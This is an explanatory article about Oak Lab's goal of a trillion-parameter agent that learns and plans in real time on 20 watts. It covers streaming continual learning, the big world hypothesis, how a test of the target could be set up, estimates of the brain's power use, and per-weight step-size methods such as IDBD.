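# Oak Lab's 20-watt target for a real-time learning agent, compared with data-center-scale AI

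## What Oak Lab has promised, and the ideas needed to judge it

Oak Lab is an artificial intelligence research company in Toronto. Its founders, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, announced it on 13 July 2026. Their long-term goal is a trillion-parameter AI agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. An agent is a program that receives observations, chooses actions and pursues a goal over time. Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and a network learns when a program changes them. The large language models behind today's chatbots also have very many parameters, but their developers set them in data centers that draw megawatts or more, and normally don't change them after release. Sutton and Javed want an agent that keeps changing its parameters for as long as it runs, using only 20 watts.

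### The founders and the announcement

Sutton is one of the creators of modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for that work. He also wrote the field's standard textbook with Andrew Barto and founded the reinforcement learning laboratory at the University of Alberta. According to *Learning from experience*, a profile from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), in 2023 he began working with John Carmack, a software engineer who had founded the startup Keen Technologies to pursue artificial general intelligence. Javed, a former doctoral student of Sutton's, also worked at Keen.

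The two left on friendly terms. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reported that Sutton praised Carmack and wrote on X that he and Javed were taking "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* includes part of the post, in which Sutton said that Oak Lab and Keen both believe in reinforcement learning and in intelligence that comes from experience at run time. But he no longer accepted the usual method of training deep neural networks, those with many layers. He called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wrote that they "need not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking".

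Sutton was already known as a critic of large-scale pretraining, as The Tech noted in *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), its account of a lecture he gave at MIT two months before the launch. He had also sketched a different kind of agent in *The Oak Architecture*, a conference abstract that said the AI industry had to some extent lost its way. Every component of that agent learns continually, and each weight has its own setting for how fast it changes. The company shares the design's name.

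The fullest version of the target, a trillion-parameter agent that "learns and plans in real time with 20 watts of energy", appears in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, which takes it from Sutton's post. BetaKit reports that the company's website calls the same goal a "holy grail". So the founders present it as a distant ambition, not as an existing product or prototype.

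### Twenty watts is a rate

The phrase "20 watts of energy" confuses power with energy. Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in joules or watt-hours. A machine that draws 20 watts uses 20 joules every second and 20 watt-hours every hour. If it runs all year, for 8,760 hours, it uses about 175 kilowatt-hours. A data center that draws one megawatt uses that much energy in ten and a half minutes.

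The slip is easy to correct, since the comparison with the brain and the words "in real time" only make sense for continuous power. The difference between power and energy still matters. A 2,000-watt computer that runs for 1% of the year also uses 175 kilowatt-hours, but it draws 100 times the target power whenever it is on. A machine that keeps to 20 watts can still use a lot of energy if it runs long enough. An agent that needed twenty years of experience to become useful would have used about 3,500 kilowatt-hours by then.

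### Parameters, training and inference

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding, with its weights as the multipliers. Suppose a network has a single weight of 8. Given the input 1, it predicts 8, but the right answer is 10, so the error is 2. A learning program then moves the weight part of the way toward the value that would have been right. The step size, or learning rate, sets how far the weight moves in response to each error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.2, to 8.2. In a large network, a procedure called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts all of them in the same way.

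For a language model, nearly all of this happens in a training run, the long computation that sets the weights before release. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference, and the weights normally stay fixed during it. Sutton objects to this arrangement. "Their weights never change," he told the investors Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast interview with both founders. Javed objects more narrowly that the model stops learning once people begin to use it. He has nothing against any amount of pretraining, or against the further tuning that developers do before release.

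Huang raised the objection that chatbots do learn in use, by storing notes about a user and adapting to whatever text they are given. Javed accepted that such context changes what a model does next, but he thinks it should accompany changes to the weights and cannot replace them. He gave the example of people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where the limbs are. At first they cannot walk, because their way of walking depended on it, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains revise something that had held true for twenty years, and Javed wants machines that can do the same. The example is a fair argument that deep revision is valuable, but it doesn't show how often an assistant that drafts letters or writes software would need it.

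### Batches, replay and the single stream

Developers usually train a network on batches of examples rather than one at a time. They compute the errors for the whole batch, then adjust each weight once. They do this partly because the quirks of individual examples tend to cancel out in an average. With 10,000 independent examples, the random part of the average is a hundred times smaller than in a single example. Batching also saves energy, because the hardware has to fetch every weight from memory before using it, and it can fetch each weight once for the whole batch. Data centers save energy the same way at inference, when they process many users' requests together.

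In a related technique called replay, a program stores past experiences and trains on them repeatedly, mixed with new ones. This helps it learn more from each experience and retain what it learned earlier, but it requires storage and a lot of repeated arithmetic.

Oak Lab intends to do without both. In streaming learning, an agent learns from each experience once, as it arrives, and then discards it. In each cycle, called a time step, the agent observes, acts and updates its weights. According to The Next Web's summary, Oak Lab holds that learning this way needs orders of magnitude less computation and energy than current practice. Part of the saving clearly comes from never processing an experience twice. But an agent with a single stream has to read each weight used in a time step from memory for just one experience, while batch training shares each read among many examples. Whether streaming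 gives a net saving with a trillion weights depends on how many of them each time step uses.

Another, more familiar problem with learning from a single stream is that new examples can damage what the model already knows. In the interview, Javed said this happens with the naive approach, in which a program takes one sample and updates the whole model with it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A second problem, in networks that train for a very long time, is loss of plasticity, in which the network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new. Continual learning, which goes on for as long as the system is in use, has to overcome both. Sutton called forgetting "totally curable", given a separate step size for every weight and a steady supply of fresh random units in the network. Javed added that developers could not simply apply these methods to an existing model. They would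 have to train a new one from the beginning, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else.

Huang pointed to Cursor as a commercial counterexample to the slogan about frozen models. Cursor's programming tool suggests the next lines of code, and the company updates the suggestion model's weights after release. Javed agreed that this counts as continual learning. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or millions of users and makes one update from the whole batch, which avoids most of the forgetting. But he said one programmer cannot teach a private copy something specific without competing against 100,000 other people's habits. Oak Lab's claim is therefore narrower than the slogan implies. Products with many users can already learn after release, and the unsolved case is an agent that has only its own experience to learn from.

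The other half of the target is planning. An agent plans when it uses a model, a set of predictions about what each action would lead to, to compare actions before it takes one. Sutton said that programs already plan very well where people can supply the model, as with the rules of Go or the permitted steps of a formal proof. His further claim that no system in the field learns a model and then plans with it is wrong if taken literally, because DeepMind's MuZero, which the company described in 2020, learned its own model of Go, chess and several dozen video games and searched ahead with it. It is easier to defend Javed's amendment that systems do not yet plan with abstractions they have discovered for themselves, such as treating "take a flight to another city" as a single step that covers thousands of small movements.

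### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed argue that even an agent trained thoroughly in advance needs to keep learning. Their reason is what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. An agent therefore cannot store the right response to every situation and has to rely on rough approximations. Since it meets only a small part of the world at any time, it does best to fit its approximation to that part and refit it when it moves on.

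For example, suppose a delivery robot's network has room for an accurate model of one district or a rough model of an entire country. If its weights are fixed, the robot must use the rough model everywhere, but if it keeps learning, it can have an accurate model of the streets it works in this month and reuse the same weights for new streets when its route changes. Researchers call this tracking, as opposed to converging on one final solution.

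Javed and Sutton set out the hypothesis in a 2024 paper, and later work has treated it more formally, but the basic argument needs no mathematics. Sutton called the hypothesis obvious because the world contains many other agents. Javed argued more sharply that neither of the two largest AI systems in existence can hold a complete model of the other, because they are equally complex. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant had made a similar point about a single agent in *Embedded Agency* (2019). To model its environment in full detail, an agent that is part of that environment would also have to model itself, and that self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent.

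Turning this into a theorem is harder, because reinforcement learning usually treats the agent and its environment as separate. In theory, one can then always make the agent larger than its environment. Earlier researchers prevented this by limiting, for example, the agent's memory or computation; Javed and Sutton's own paper considered a limit on energy. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such limits are somewhat arbitrary and hide the benefits of larger agents. They instead derive the limit from the agent's position inside the environment.

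Lewandowski and colleagues model the environment as a world of identical cells that all change according to the same local rule and can together run any computer program. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white squares in which each square's next color depends on its own color and those of its eight neighbors. The agent is a program running in a finite patch of this world, and the world is larger than the agent however much the agent grows. The agent's inputs arrive across the edge of the patch, and its parameters are part of the state inside. The researchers prove that such a program is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that observes only part of an environment with infinitely many possible states.

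They then need a standard by which to call one agent better than another, and they propose interactivity. The definition rests on algorithmic complexity: the complexity of a string of symbols $x$, given another string $y$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when it receives $y$,

$$K(x \mid y) = \min\{\,|c| : U(c,y) = x\,\},$$

where $U$ is a universal computer, $c$ a program for it and $|c|$ the program's length. Interactivity is high when an agent's future behavior is complex taken alone but predictable from its past. An agent that repeats itself scores low because its behavior is simple, and an agent that acts at random scores low because its past is no guide to its future. An agent's capacity puts a ceiling on its interactivity, and under this measure an agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

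That result supports the hypothesis with some reservations. The measure rewards behavior that keeps becoming more complex, so it is not very surprising that agents with fixed weights fall short of the optimum. The theorem also doesn't quantify how much an agent loses by stopping, and in a stable job the loss might be small. Four of the paper's five authors have posts at Alberta, so the support doesn't come from a rival school, although reviewers for NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences, picked the paper for a spotlight, according to the listing by Lewandowski and colleagues. The experiments are more awkward for Oak Lab. Lewandowski and colleagues measured how much continual learning reduced an agent's prediction errors compared with a copy that had stopped learning. Deep linear networks, which can represent only simple proportional relationships, did better as they grew,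 but deep nonlinear networks, the kind behind practically every modern AI system, struggled to sustain the benefit.

The argument in the Sequoia interview centered on simulation. Many AI companies now generate artificial training data or train in simulated worlds, and Huang said this has worked well for the newer self-driving car companies. Sutton replied that any program that generates data describes a small world, which leaves out things like wear in a robot's motors and the thoughts of other people. Javed asked who builds the simulator. Engineers have to write it, then repeatedly find and fix the places where it differs from reality. Someone who wanted a drone that steers by echolocation, like a bat, would first have to find experts who understood the problem. Javed would rather have the agent learn its own simulator from experience and correct it when its predictions fail. This is a good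 argument that simulators are expensive and that engineers can build them for only a limited number of tasks. By the same argument, simulation does work where a company can afford the engineers.

The hypothesis is a reason to build agents that keep learning, but it does not imply a 20-watt limit or any other. If the world is always more complex than the agent, a larger agent with more power will generally track it better, so someone who accepts the hypothesis could just as well build one that fills a data center. The case for low power needs separate premises about algorithms and hardware. One of them, which Sutton mentioned only in passing, is that owners could copy an experienced agent and let the copy keep learning, instead of training each new model from the internet again.

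### What the founders concede

When Lin remarked that a trillion parameters on 20 watts sounded ambitious, Javed replied, "with current technology, I would say it's also impossible". He said that just keeping a trillion parameters in today's memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He expects the target to become achievable in five to ten years, between 2031 and 2036, if hardware keeps improving and the right algorithms exist. Sutton supported this estimate with a Moore's law calculation that starts at 2,000 watts today. He also hopes to have much better methods for continual deep learning within "the next couple years", which would give outsiders something to examine well before 2031.

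The founders also expect poor results at first. Javed thinks results will almost certainly get worse before they get better, because a new approach starts out behind one that the whole industry has spent years refining. He argued that large laboratories cannot take such a path because their products tie them to the current one. He and Sutton plan to begin with a small team, mostly of people they already have in mind. This is all reasonable for basic research, but poor early results would fit the founders' expectations about as well as they would fit failure, so neither benchmark scores nor the lack of them will be strong evidence at first.

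The interviewers were not neutral, because Sequoia co-led Oak Lab's funding round with Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners. Javed announced the round in November 2026, and Nichols (2026) then reported the lead investors in *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures*. Flying Fish Ventures also took part, and none of the investors has disclosed the amount. Sequoia had earlier invested in Keen, whose first round, in 2022, raised $20 million according to Amii. Huang and Lin nevertheless pressed the founders on several points. Javed's admission that the goal is impossible today is more credible because he made it to investors, and a founder gains little by telling them that. This reason for trusting him does not apply to his forecast of five to ten years, which depends on expected improvements in both chips and algorithms.

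## Deciding what would count as meeting the target

Sutton and Javed specified a size, a behavior and a power level, but no level of ability. An engineer who took their wording literally could meet the target today with a useless machine. A one-terabyte flash drive has room for a trillion one-byte numbers and draws less than 10 watts. The engineer could connect it to a small processor and have a program learn tic-tac-toe, looking a move or two ahead and adjusting a few thousand of the numbers as it played. The machine would have a trillion parameters, nearly all of them unused, and it would learn and plan in real time on less than 20 watts.

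Javed told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that storage alone would probably exceed 20 watts. This is plausible for the fast working memory that a processor reads constantly, but not true of a flash drive, which keeps its contents with the power off. So he seems to assume that the agent will use a large part of its network often, and a judge should make that a condition of meeting the target.

Requiring every weight to change often would be a mistake, though. Under Sutton's remedy for forgetting, most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would barely change most of the network. A weight that rarely changes can still matter each time the agent uses it. A better check is to delete the weights that have stayed the same and see whether the agent gets worse. Deleting them from the tic-tac-toe machine would not change how it plays.

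The target also needs a rule for counting parameters. In *The Oak Architecture*, each weight has a step size that is also a learned parameter, so a network with a trillion weights has to store at least two trillion numbers. If both kinds counted, a network with only half a trillion weights could reach a trillion parameters. Counting only the weights is fairer and keeps the figure comparable with those for language models.

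Javed said he expects the new approach to eventually perform about as well as today's best systems, but he didn't say on which tasks. A judge could start with a lower bar, requiring the agent to outperform any conventional program that runs on the same hardware within 20 watts. If it can't, an ordinary small model would do just as well without continual learning.

### Where to put the meter

The result also depends on which parts of the machine the meter covers. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures from the chip designer William Dally and colleagues. Adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule), while fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. A chip using 20 watts for additions alone could do a million billion of them a second, but only about 15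 billion if the 20 watts also had to cover fetching both numbers each time. Large memories usually sit on separate chips, so a meter on the processor could miss most of the energy use.

The wall socket is the strictest place to measure power and the hardest to dispute, because a meter there counts what the processor, memory and fans use as well as what the power supply loses. If the supply wastes a tenth of what it draws, a device that uses 20 watts takes about 22 from the wall.

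Whether to count the power used by sensors and motors is less clear. Sutton imagines many kinds of agents, including some that route data through the internet or serve as the interface on someone's phone, and those have no motors. Counting motors would also make a robot's score depend on the weight of its arms. It makes sense to leave motor power out of the total and report it separately, along with the electricity that runs a robot's camera. But the processing that turns the camera's pictures into something the agent can use belongs inside the 20 watts, because the brain's power use includes that kind of processing.

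The power used by any remote computer that learns or plans for the agent should count toward the 20 watts. Otherwise, the agent could send its hard questions to a language model in a data center and use almost no power of its own. It should still be allowed to look up information such as a train timetable, as people do. The simplest way to enforce the rule is to disconnect the agent from the network during the test.

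### Average power and real time

The 20-watt target could be an average or a ceiling. The brain's average and peak power are close. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar's laboratory found that a brain working on a task uses only 5% more energy than a resting one. Single regions vary more, from half the resting waking rate in deep sleep to almost 50% above it during sensory stimulation, according to *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism*.

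An agent that imitated the brain would therefore stay close to 20 watts from minute to minute. The average must also include any time the agent spends offline. Suppose a robot draws 20 watts for sixteen hours of work and then 500 watts for eight hours while it reorganizes what it has learned. It averages 180 watts over the day, and it also isn't learning in real time.

The founders haven't said how many time steps a second "real time" means. In practice an agent runs in real time if it finishes each cycle before the next observation arrives, so the rate depends on the task. The energy available for one step is the power $P$ divided by the number of steps per second $f$:

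$$E_{\text{step}} = \frac{P}{f}.$$

At 10 steps a second, which might suit a slow robot, 20 watts allows 2 joules per step. A drone that corrects its balance 1,000 times a second would have 0.02 joules per step, and an agent that adjusts a building's heating once a minute would have 1,200. Because the target could be hopeless for one task and easy for another, a judge has to set the rate beforehand, based on what the task needs rather than what the hardware can manage.

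### Energy spent before the test

If developers pretrain the agent or copy it from an experienced one, its weights already hold the results of a lot of earlier computation when the test begins. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about $10^{10}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations on two numbers) to classify a picture but took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as many.

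Copying spreads this cost. If the original training used energy $E_0$, and $N$ copies each run for a time $T$, then each copy's full share of power is

$$P_{\text{full}} = P + \frac{E_0}{N\,T}.$$

If a training run used one gigawatt-hour and each copy of the agent ran for five years, training would add about 23 watts per copy for a thousand copies, more than doubling the power of a 20-watt agent, but only about a fortieth of a watt per copy for a million. Since nobody knows in advance how many copies there will be, a judge should report both the power during the test, which is what the target covers, and the total energy used to produce the weights the agent started with, including the training of any ancestor.

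As a rough comparison for the second figure, a human brain uses about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, or 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years. The hypothetical gigawatt-hour is about 285 times that. The comparison favors the brain, because evolution has already given a newborn a body plan, a layout of brain regions, drives and ways of learning. These took hundreds of millions of years of animals living and dying to develop, and the 3.5 megawatt-hours include none of the energy used along the way. The human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, too little to list the strength of each connection, so much of the detail has to come from growth and experience. But engineers who want an equally good starting point will have to design one or search for it by experiment, which also takes energy.

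### Where the brain's 20 watts come from

The brain's 20-watt figure goes back to measurements of oxygen in the blood. *Where Is the Oxygen?* quotes the physiologist Seymour Kety, who compared the oxygen in blood entering and leaving the brain and arrived at about 50 milliliters a minute for a brain of average weight, about 20% of what the whole body uses at rest. Burning glucose releases about 21 kilojoules per liter of oxygen, so 50 milliliters a minute is roughly 17 watts. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the brain's needs at about 400 kilocalories a day, or a little over 19 watts. Twenty watts is a reasonable round number for both estimates.

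In *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), a Chinese interview from six days after the launch, Sutton himself seems to have put the brain's power use at about 60 watts. This may be a slip or a mistranslation. The measurements don't support the figure, and a judge who accepted it would allow the agent three times as much power.

Most of the brain's 20 watts goes to things an engineer wouldn't call computing. In the preprint *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) separated the energy that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses for computation from the energy it uses for communication. Computation is roughly the work a neuron does to combine its inputs, and communication is mainly the electrical pulses that neurons send to each other. They put computation at 0.2 watts and long-distance communication at more than 20 times as much. In the 2021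 journal version, they lowered their estimate for computation to 0.1 watts and put communication at 3.5 watts, 35 times as much.

*Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) uses a full energy budget from Levy and Calvert that starts with 17.0 watts of glucose. The brain leaves about 11% of this unoxidized and loses 8.89 watts as heat. About 6.2 watts remain as ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, and half of that goes to the gray matter of the cortex. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) instead assumes that cells capture 1,235 of the 2,801 kilojoules in each mole of glucose, which gives 9.6 usable watts for the whole brain and 4.4 for the cortex.

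A brain's power consumption can be put at 20, 10, 6 or 0.1 watts, depending on what is counted. Oak Lab chose the 20-watt figure, which counts all the fuel the brain takes in, including conversion losses. The closest equivalent for a computer is the power it draws at the wall, and comparing the 20 watts with a processor's consumption alone would be inconsistent. The match isn't exact, because wall power includes the computer's fans, while the 20 watts exclude the heart, which delivers the brain's fuel and removes its heat.

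The total should also include idle power, because the brain uses much of its energy to stay ready. Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) cites a breakdown in which maintaining resting voltage takes 28% of the brain's energy in neurons and another 10% in supporting cells, while pulses take about 13%. Sandberg adds that the brain would exceed its normal energy use if neurons averaged more than 3.1 pulses a second, so most neurons have to be quiet most of the time.

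### Synapses and operations

A network with a trillion parameters would still be smaller than a brain. Sandberg cites an estimate of $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between neurons, which is a thousand times more. Other common estimates are nearer $10^{14}$. A synapse is also more complicated than a single number, although its strength plays much the same role as a weight. Carlsmith mentions that when Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, the synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

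With $10^{15}$ synapses, the brain has 20 femtowatts per synapse, while Oak Lab's agent would have 20 picowatts per weight, a thousand times more. In this respect, the target is much easier than matching the brain. It could still be very hard to meet, because electronics may need more than a thousand times as much energy per connection as the brain does.

Computing power is harder to compare, because a brain doesn't perform FLOP. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, asked how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do what a brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and looked at evidence from the brain's mechanisms, its communication bandwidth, and artificial networks that do the work of a known part of the brain, such as the retina. He also used a physical limit, Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules,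 so 20 watts allows no more than about $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures a second.

He found estimates from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP a second plausible, thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$. In IFLScience's *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power*, Advait Madhavan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology credited the brain with the equivalent of $10^{18}$ operations a second, a popular figure that is above this plausible range.

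| Operations per second | Standing of the estimate | Energy for each on 20 W |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | low end of Carlsmith's plausible range | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ J |
| $10^{15}$ | more likely than not enough | $2 \times 10^{-14}$ J |
| $10^{17}$ | high end of the plausible range | $2 \times 10^{-16}$ J |
| $10^{18}$ | Madhavan's popular figure | $2 \times 10^{-17}$ J |
| $10^{21}$ | less than a 10% chance of needing more | $2 \times 10^{-20}$ J |

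At $10^{15}$ operations a second, 20 watts leaves 20 femtojoules for each operation, the same as Dally's figure for one addition. That comparison counts only the energy used by the adders, so it doesn't show that digital chips have caught up with the brain. Carlsmith's estimates assume that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, and they leave out training. He estimated how much computation would be enough, not the minimum, so a more efficient program might need less. His range is too wide for a judge to use it to decide how much arithmetic an Oak agent should do.

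The brain shows that a physical system can learn and plan on about 20 watts with far more than a trillion adjustable connections. Physics may allow much greater efficiency, since Levy and Calvert calculated that a neuron's computation takes about $10^8$ times as much energy per bit as the best possible device. Neither fact shows that digital chips can learn and plan on 20 watts. The brain stores its memories in the same connections that carry its signals, whereas most computers repeatedly move weights between memory and processor. No one has yet described the brain's learning method in a form that a programmer could use.

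### A test protocol

A useful test would give the agent a task that changes without warning. *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026), a newsletter from New York University's Center for Data Science, gives suitable examples for a robot: the lighting changes, an object weighs less than expected, or a familiar job moves to a different space. A delivery robot could be tested in one district, then another, then the first again, and then dozens more. Someone outside the company should choose the changes and keep them secret.

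The control is a frozen copy of the learning agent. It starts with the same weights and runs through the same sequence on the same hardware, but its weights never change. It should keep its short-term memory, so that any advantage the learning agent gains over it comes from changes to the weights.

Simulation makes it easy to give both agents identical conditions. Virtual environments and games, which appear in *Research Directions*, a set of slides from the founders' previous employer, Keen Technologies, would be enough for the early rounds. Since Sutton regards every simulator as a small world, the final rounds should take place in the physical world. He told 金 about a project in Beijing, run by his nonprofit Openmind with a Chinese company, to build robots that can survive months of trial and error. Tests on such robots could run long enough to expose slow failures.

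Learning speed is the number of time steps the agent needs after a change to reach a performance level the judge set beforehand. Retention is its performance on first returning to an old district, divided by its performance when it left. The judge needs both measures because a frozen program would have perfect retention without learning anything. NEC Labs America's *Updating What AI Knows Without Breaking What It Already Knows* (2026) follows this principle for RILKE, a method for changing what a language model knows, and reports that the model stayed accurate across 1,000 edits and kept its general reasoning. People supply the corrections for RILKE, while an Oak agent would have to discover for itself that something had changed. Comparing the agent's learning speed in the fiftieth district with its speed in the first would also reveal any loss of plasticity.

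To test planning separately, the judge can change the destination but keep the streets the same. An agent with a good model of the district can work out a new route at once, while one that has only learned habits needs more practice. Sutton would set a higher standard. In a talk covered by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, he said that a model should be able to answer whether taking a particular job would make its owner happy. The judge could test for something closer to this by having a robot choose between taking a short route today and spending the day exploring, which would shorten every later trip.

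A meter at the wall records the power throughout the test, and the judge divides the total energy by the number of time steps. *Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure* breaks down the energy use of chips modeled on networks of neurons by measuring the idle system, switching on one function after another, including learning, and subtracting the earlier readings. A judge could do the same here. Suppose the device draws 6 watts when idle, 14 with the frozen copy running and 19 with the learning agent. At 10 steps a second, the agent uses 1.9 joules per step, including 0.5 for learning.

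Suppose also that both agents begin by making 60% of their deliveries on time in a new district. After three hours, the learning agent has reached 85%, using 57 watt-hours, while the frozen copy is still at 60%. The learning agent was at 90% when it left the first district and starts at 81% when it returns, so its retention is 0.9. That would be a success if it held up over repeated runs and if no conventional program did as well on the same 20 watts. If the frozen copy also reached 85%, the test would have shown an efficient robot but no benefit from continual learning.

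## Choosing a method that learns from each experience once

Ordinary gradient descent moves weights in the direction that reduces the error. It works badly on a single stream of experience because each example changes every weight, with one step size for the whole network. Suppose a delivery robot predicts its travel time by adding up 1,000 weights, one for each feature of the trip, such as the street, the hour or the rain. One day a dog delays the robot, and it arrives ten minutes later than predicted. With a step size of 0.001, each weight rises by 0.01, so the prediction for the same trip rises by the full ten minutes, although the dog will probably be gone tomorrow. The prediction for a trip in another district that shares 600 of these features rises by six minutes, even though it was already correct. This is a small-scale example of catastrophic forgetting. A smaller step size would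 limit the damage but slow all of the robot's learning.

In a batch of 100 trips, the one with the dog would count for only a hundredth of the average. With replay, trips from the other district would come up again and correct the six minutes, but the stored experience can take up far more memory than the network. A program that learns Atari video games with replay may keep its last million steps. At 84 by 84 pixels and one byte per pixel, those pictures take up about 7 gigabytes, while the network's weights can fit in less than a megabyte.

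A long stream can also leave the network unable to learn. Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a result. The weights start out random, so different units respond to different things, but training gradually reduces that variety. One common type of unit outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. If its weights drift until the sum is negative for every input the agent receives, the unit no longer affects the error, so gradient descent stops changing its weights and its output stays at zero. When this happens to enough units, the network loses its plasticity, or ability to learn.

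Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, measured how much reinforcement learning depends on stored experience. They took three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and SAC, and cut their memory of past experience to a single step. Even with the best of 30 settings for each task, the median results on 58 Atari games and on 50 simulated control tasks were both close to those of an agent acting at random. The algorithms learned well with large buffers of past experience but poorly with small ones. Older algorithms designed for streaming also failed when used with deep networks. Elsayed and colleagues call this failure the stream barrier.

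Without an average to rely on, an agent has to control how each update is shared among the weights and how large it is, and it has to keep the network able to learn. Researchers have mostly worked on these problems separately, and much of the work comes from Sutton and his colleagues in Alberta.

### A separate step size for every weight

In 1992 Sutton published incremental delta-bar-delta, or IDBD, an algorithm for linear models, which predict by adding up weighted inputs as the robot above does. Each weight $w$ has its own step size $\alpha = e^{\beta}$, and the program learns $\beta$ from experience. The exponential keeps the step size positive. Each weight also has a trace $h$, a fading record of its recent updates, so the program stores three numbers per weight. At each time step it computes the error $\delta$, the right answer minus the prediction. Then, for every weight and its input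 $x$, it makes these changes in order:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \theta\,\delta\,x\,h$$

$$\alpha \leftarrow e^{\beta}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,x$$

$$h \leftarrow h\,\max(0,\,1-\alpha x^2) + \alpha\,\delta\,x$$

The current example changes the weight in proportion to $\delta x$. If $\delta x$ has the same sign as the trace, the weight has been moving steadily in one direction, but too slowly, so its step size grows. If the signs differ, the weight is moving back and forth, so its step size shrinks. The meta step size $\theta$ sets how fast the step sizes change.

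The rule for $\beta$ is itself gradient descent, one level up. Changing $\beta$ slightly changes half the squared error at the rate $-\delta x\,\partial w/\partial\beta$, if one ignores its effect on the other weights. The trace estimates $\partial w/\partial\beta$, or how different the weight would now be if its $\beta$ had been slightly larger all along. Differentiating the weight update gives

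$$\frac{\partial w_{\text{new}}}{\partial \beta} \approx h + \alpha\,\delta\,x - \alpha x^2 h,$$

which is the rule for $h$, apart from the $\max$, a safeguard that stops the first factor from turning negative.

Suppose, for example, that the right answer is always 2, a useful input is always 1, and a noise input alternates between 1 and −1. The ideal weights are 2 and 0. Both weights start at zero with step sizes of 0.1, and $\theta$ is 0.5, large enough to make the changes visible. In the first step, the traces are zero, so IDBD behaves like ordinary gradient descent and both weights rise by 0.2. In the second step, the noise input is −1, so the error pushes its weight down while its trace is positive. Its $\beta$ changes by 0.5 × 2 × (−1) × 0.2 = −0.2, which cuts its step size to 0.082. The useful input's $\beta$ rises by 0.2.

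| Step | Noise input | Error | Step size, useful | Step size, noise | Weight, useful | Weight, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −1 | 2.00 | 0.122 | 0.082 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.52 | 0.168 | 0.083 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.46 | 0.261 | 0.075 | 1.08 | 0.05 |

By the fourth step, the useful input's step size is 3.5 times the noise input's. With fixed step sizes of 0.1, the useful weight would have reached only 0.72. The noise weight would have been exactly 0, slightly better than under IDBD, because noise that alternates this regularly cancels itself out. The noise input's step size takes longer to become small enough to matter.

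Adam and RMSProp, the usual optimizers for deep networks, also give each weight its own step size. They divide each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. In *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, Degris, Javed, Sutton and two colleagues (2024) argue that gradient size is the wrong criterion because it does not account for whether changing the step size reduces the error.

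The main test has 20 random inputs. Fifteen have a true weight of zero, and the other five have true weights of 1 or −1, one of which changes sign every 20 examples. A good learner should ignore the fifteen and track the changing weights of the five. Over 200,000 steps, IDBD did as well as a program given the list of inputs to ignore. Adam and RMSProp did slightly worse than plain gradient descent with one shared step size. Both methods divide each input's step by the average size of its gradient. That size is about the same for all 20 inputs, because they vary by the same amount and share the same error, so all of them end up with about the same step size.

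Another test has a single weight that follows a drifting target through noise. If the noise has variance 1 and the target drifts by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2$ at each step, the best step size is

$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{-\sigma^2 + \sqrt{\sigma^4 + 4\sigma^2}}{2}.$$

The best step size is about 0.1 for a slow drift of $\sigma = 0.1$ and about 0.9 for a fast drift of $\sigma = 3$. IDBD's step size followed the best value as the researchers changed the drift. RMSProp reduced its step size as the drift got faster, because faster drift causes larger errors and RMSProp takes smaller steps when errors are larger.

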